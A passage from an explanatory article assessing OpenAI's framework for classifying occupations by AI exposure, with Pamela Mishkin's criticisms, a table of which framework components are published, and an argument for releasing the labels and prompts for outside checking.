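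The criticism most relevant to the framework comes from Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, pushed the company to share its usage data, and left in May 2026. Mishkin told Tiku that usage data can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. To learn that, one would have to watch a company redesign its whole workflow to do without the worker. Richmond's check of the categories against ChatGPT conversations has the same weakness.

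Mishkin also thinks AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which AI replaces every worker and pay too little attention to other changes, such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring. Richmond's categories allow for more than automation, but they sort occupations mainly by how many workers employers may need, so a call center that keeps all its staff but uses software to time every conversation could look like a success.

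### What outsiders can check

As of early December 2026, no outside economist appears to have published a detailed critique of the framework, perhaps partly because outsiders can recalculate so little of it.

| Part of the framework | Public | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure | The 2023 task ratings and O\*NET's task lists | OpenAI's estimates of the time each task takes |
| Human necessity | Definitions and some examples | The prompt or rules, and most of the labels |
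| Demand elasticity | A description of the question and a few estimates | The full prompt and most of the estimates |
| Net employment effect | A general description | The calculation and most of the results |
| ChatGPT use | Shares of work requests for 165 activities, since October 2026 | The link from conversations to each occupation's tasks |
| Unemployment | The government's household survey | The list of occupations in each category |

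Outsiders can therefore roughly check which jobs are highly exposed, but they cannot check how OpenAI divides those jobs by risk, reorganization and growth. That division is the framework's main contribution, and it depends on the measures with the least published detail.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the conversations private. Chin and Richmond explain that they never read the messages in their study and relied on ChatGPT to classify them.

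OpenAI produced the necessity labels and demand estimates from public job descriptions, so privacy can't explain why they are missing. Publishing them with the prompts would reveal nothing about any user, and would do more to address doubts about OpenAI's independence than another statement from a spokesperson.

Economists could do this without waiting for OpenAI, because Richmond describes the demand question in enough detail for them to ask other companies' models a similar one. If those models gave similar answers, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI's interests had shaped the estimates.
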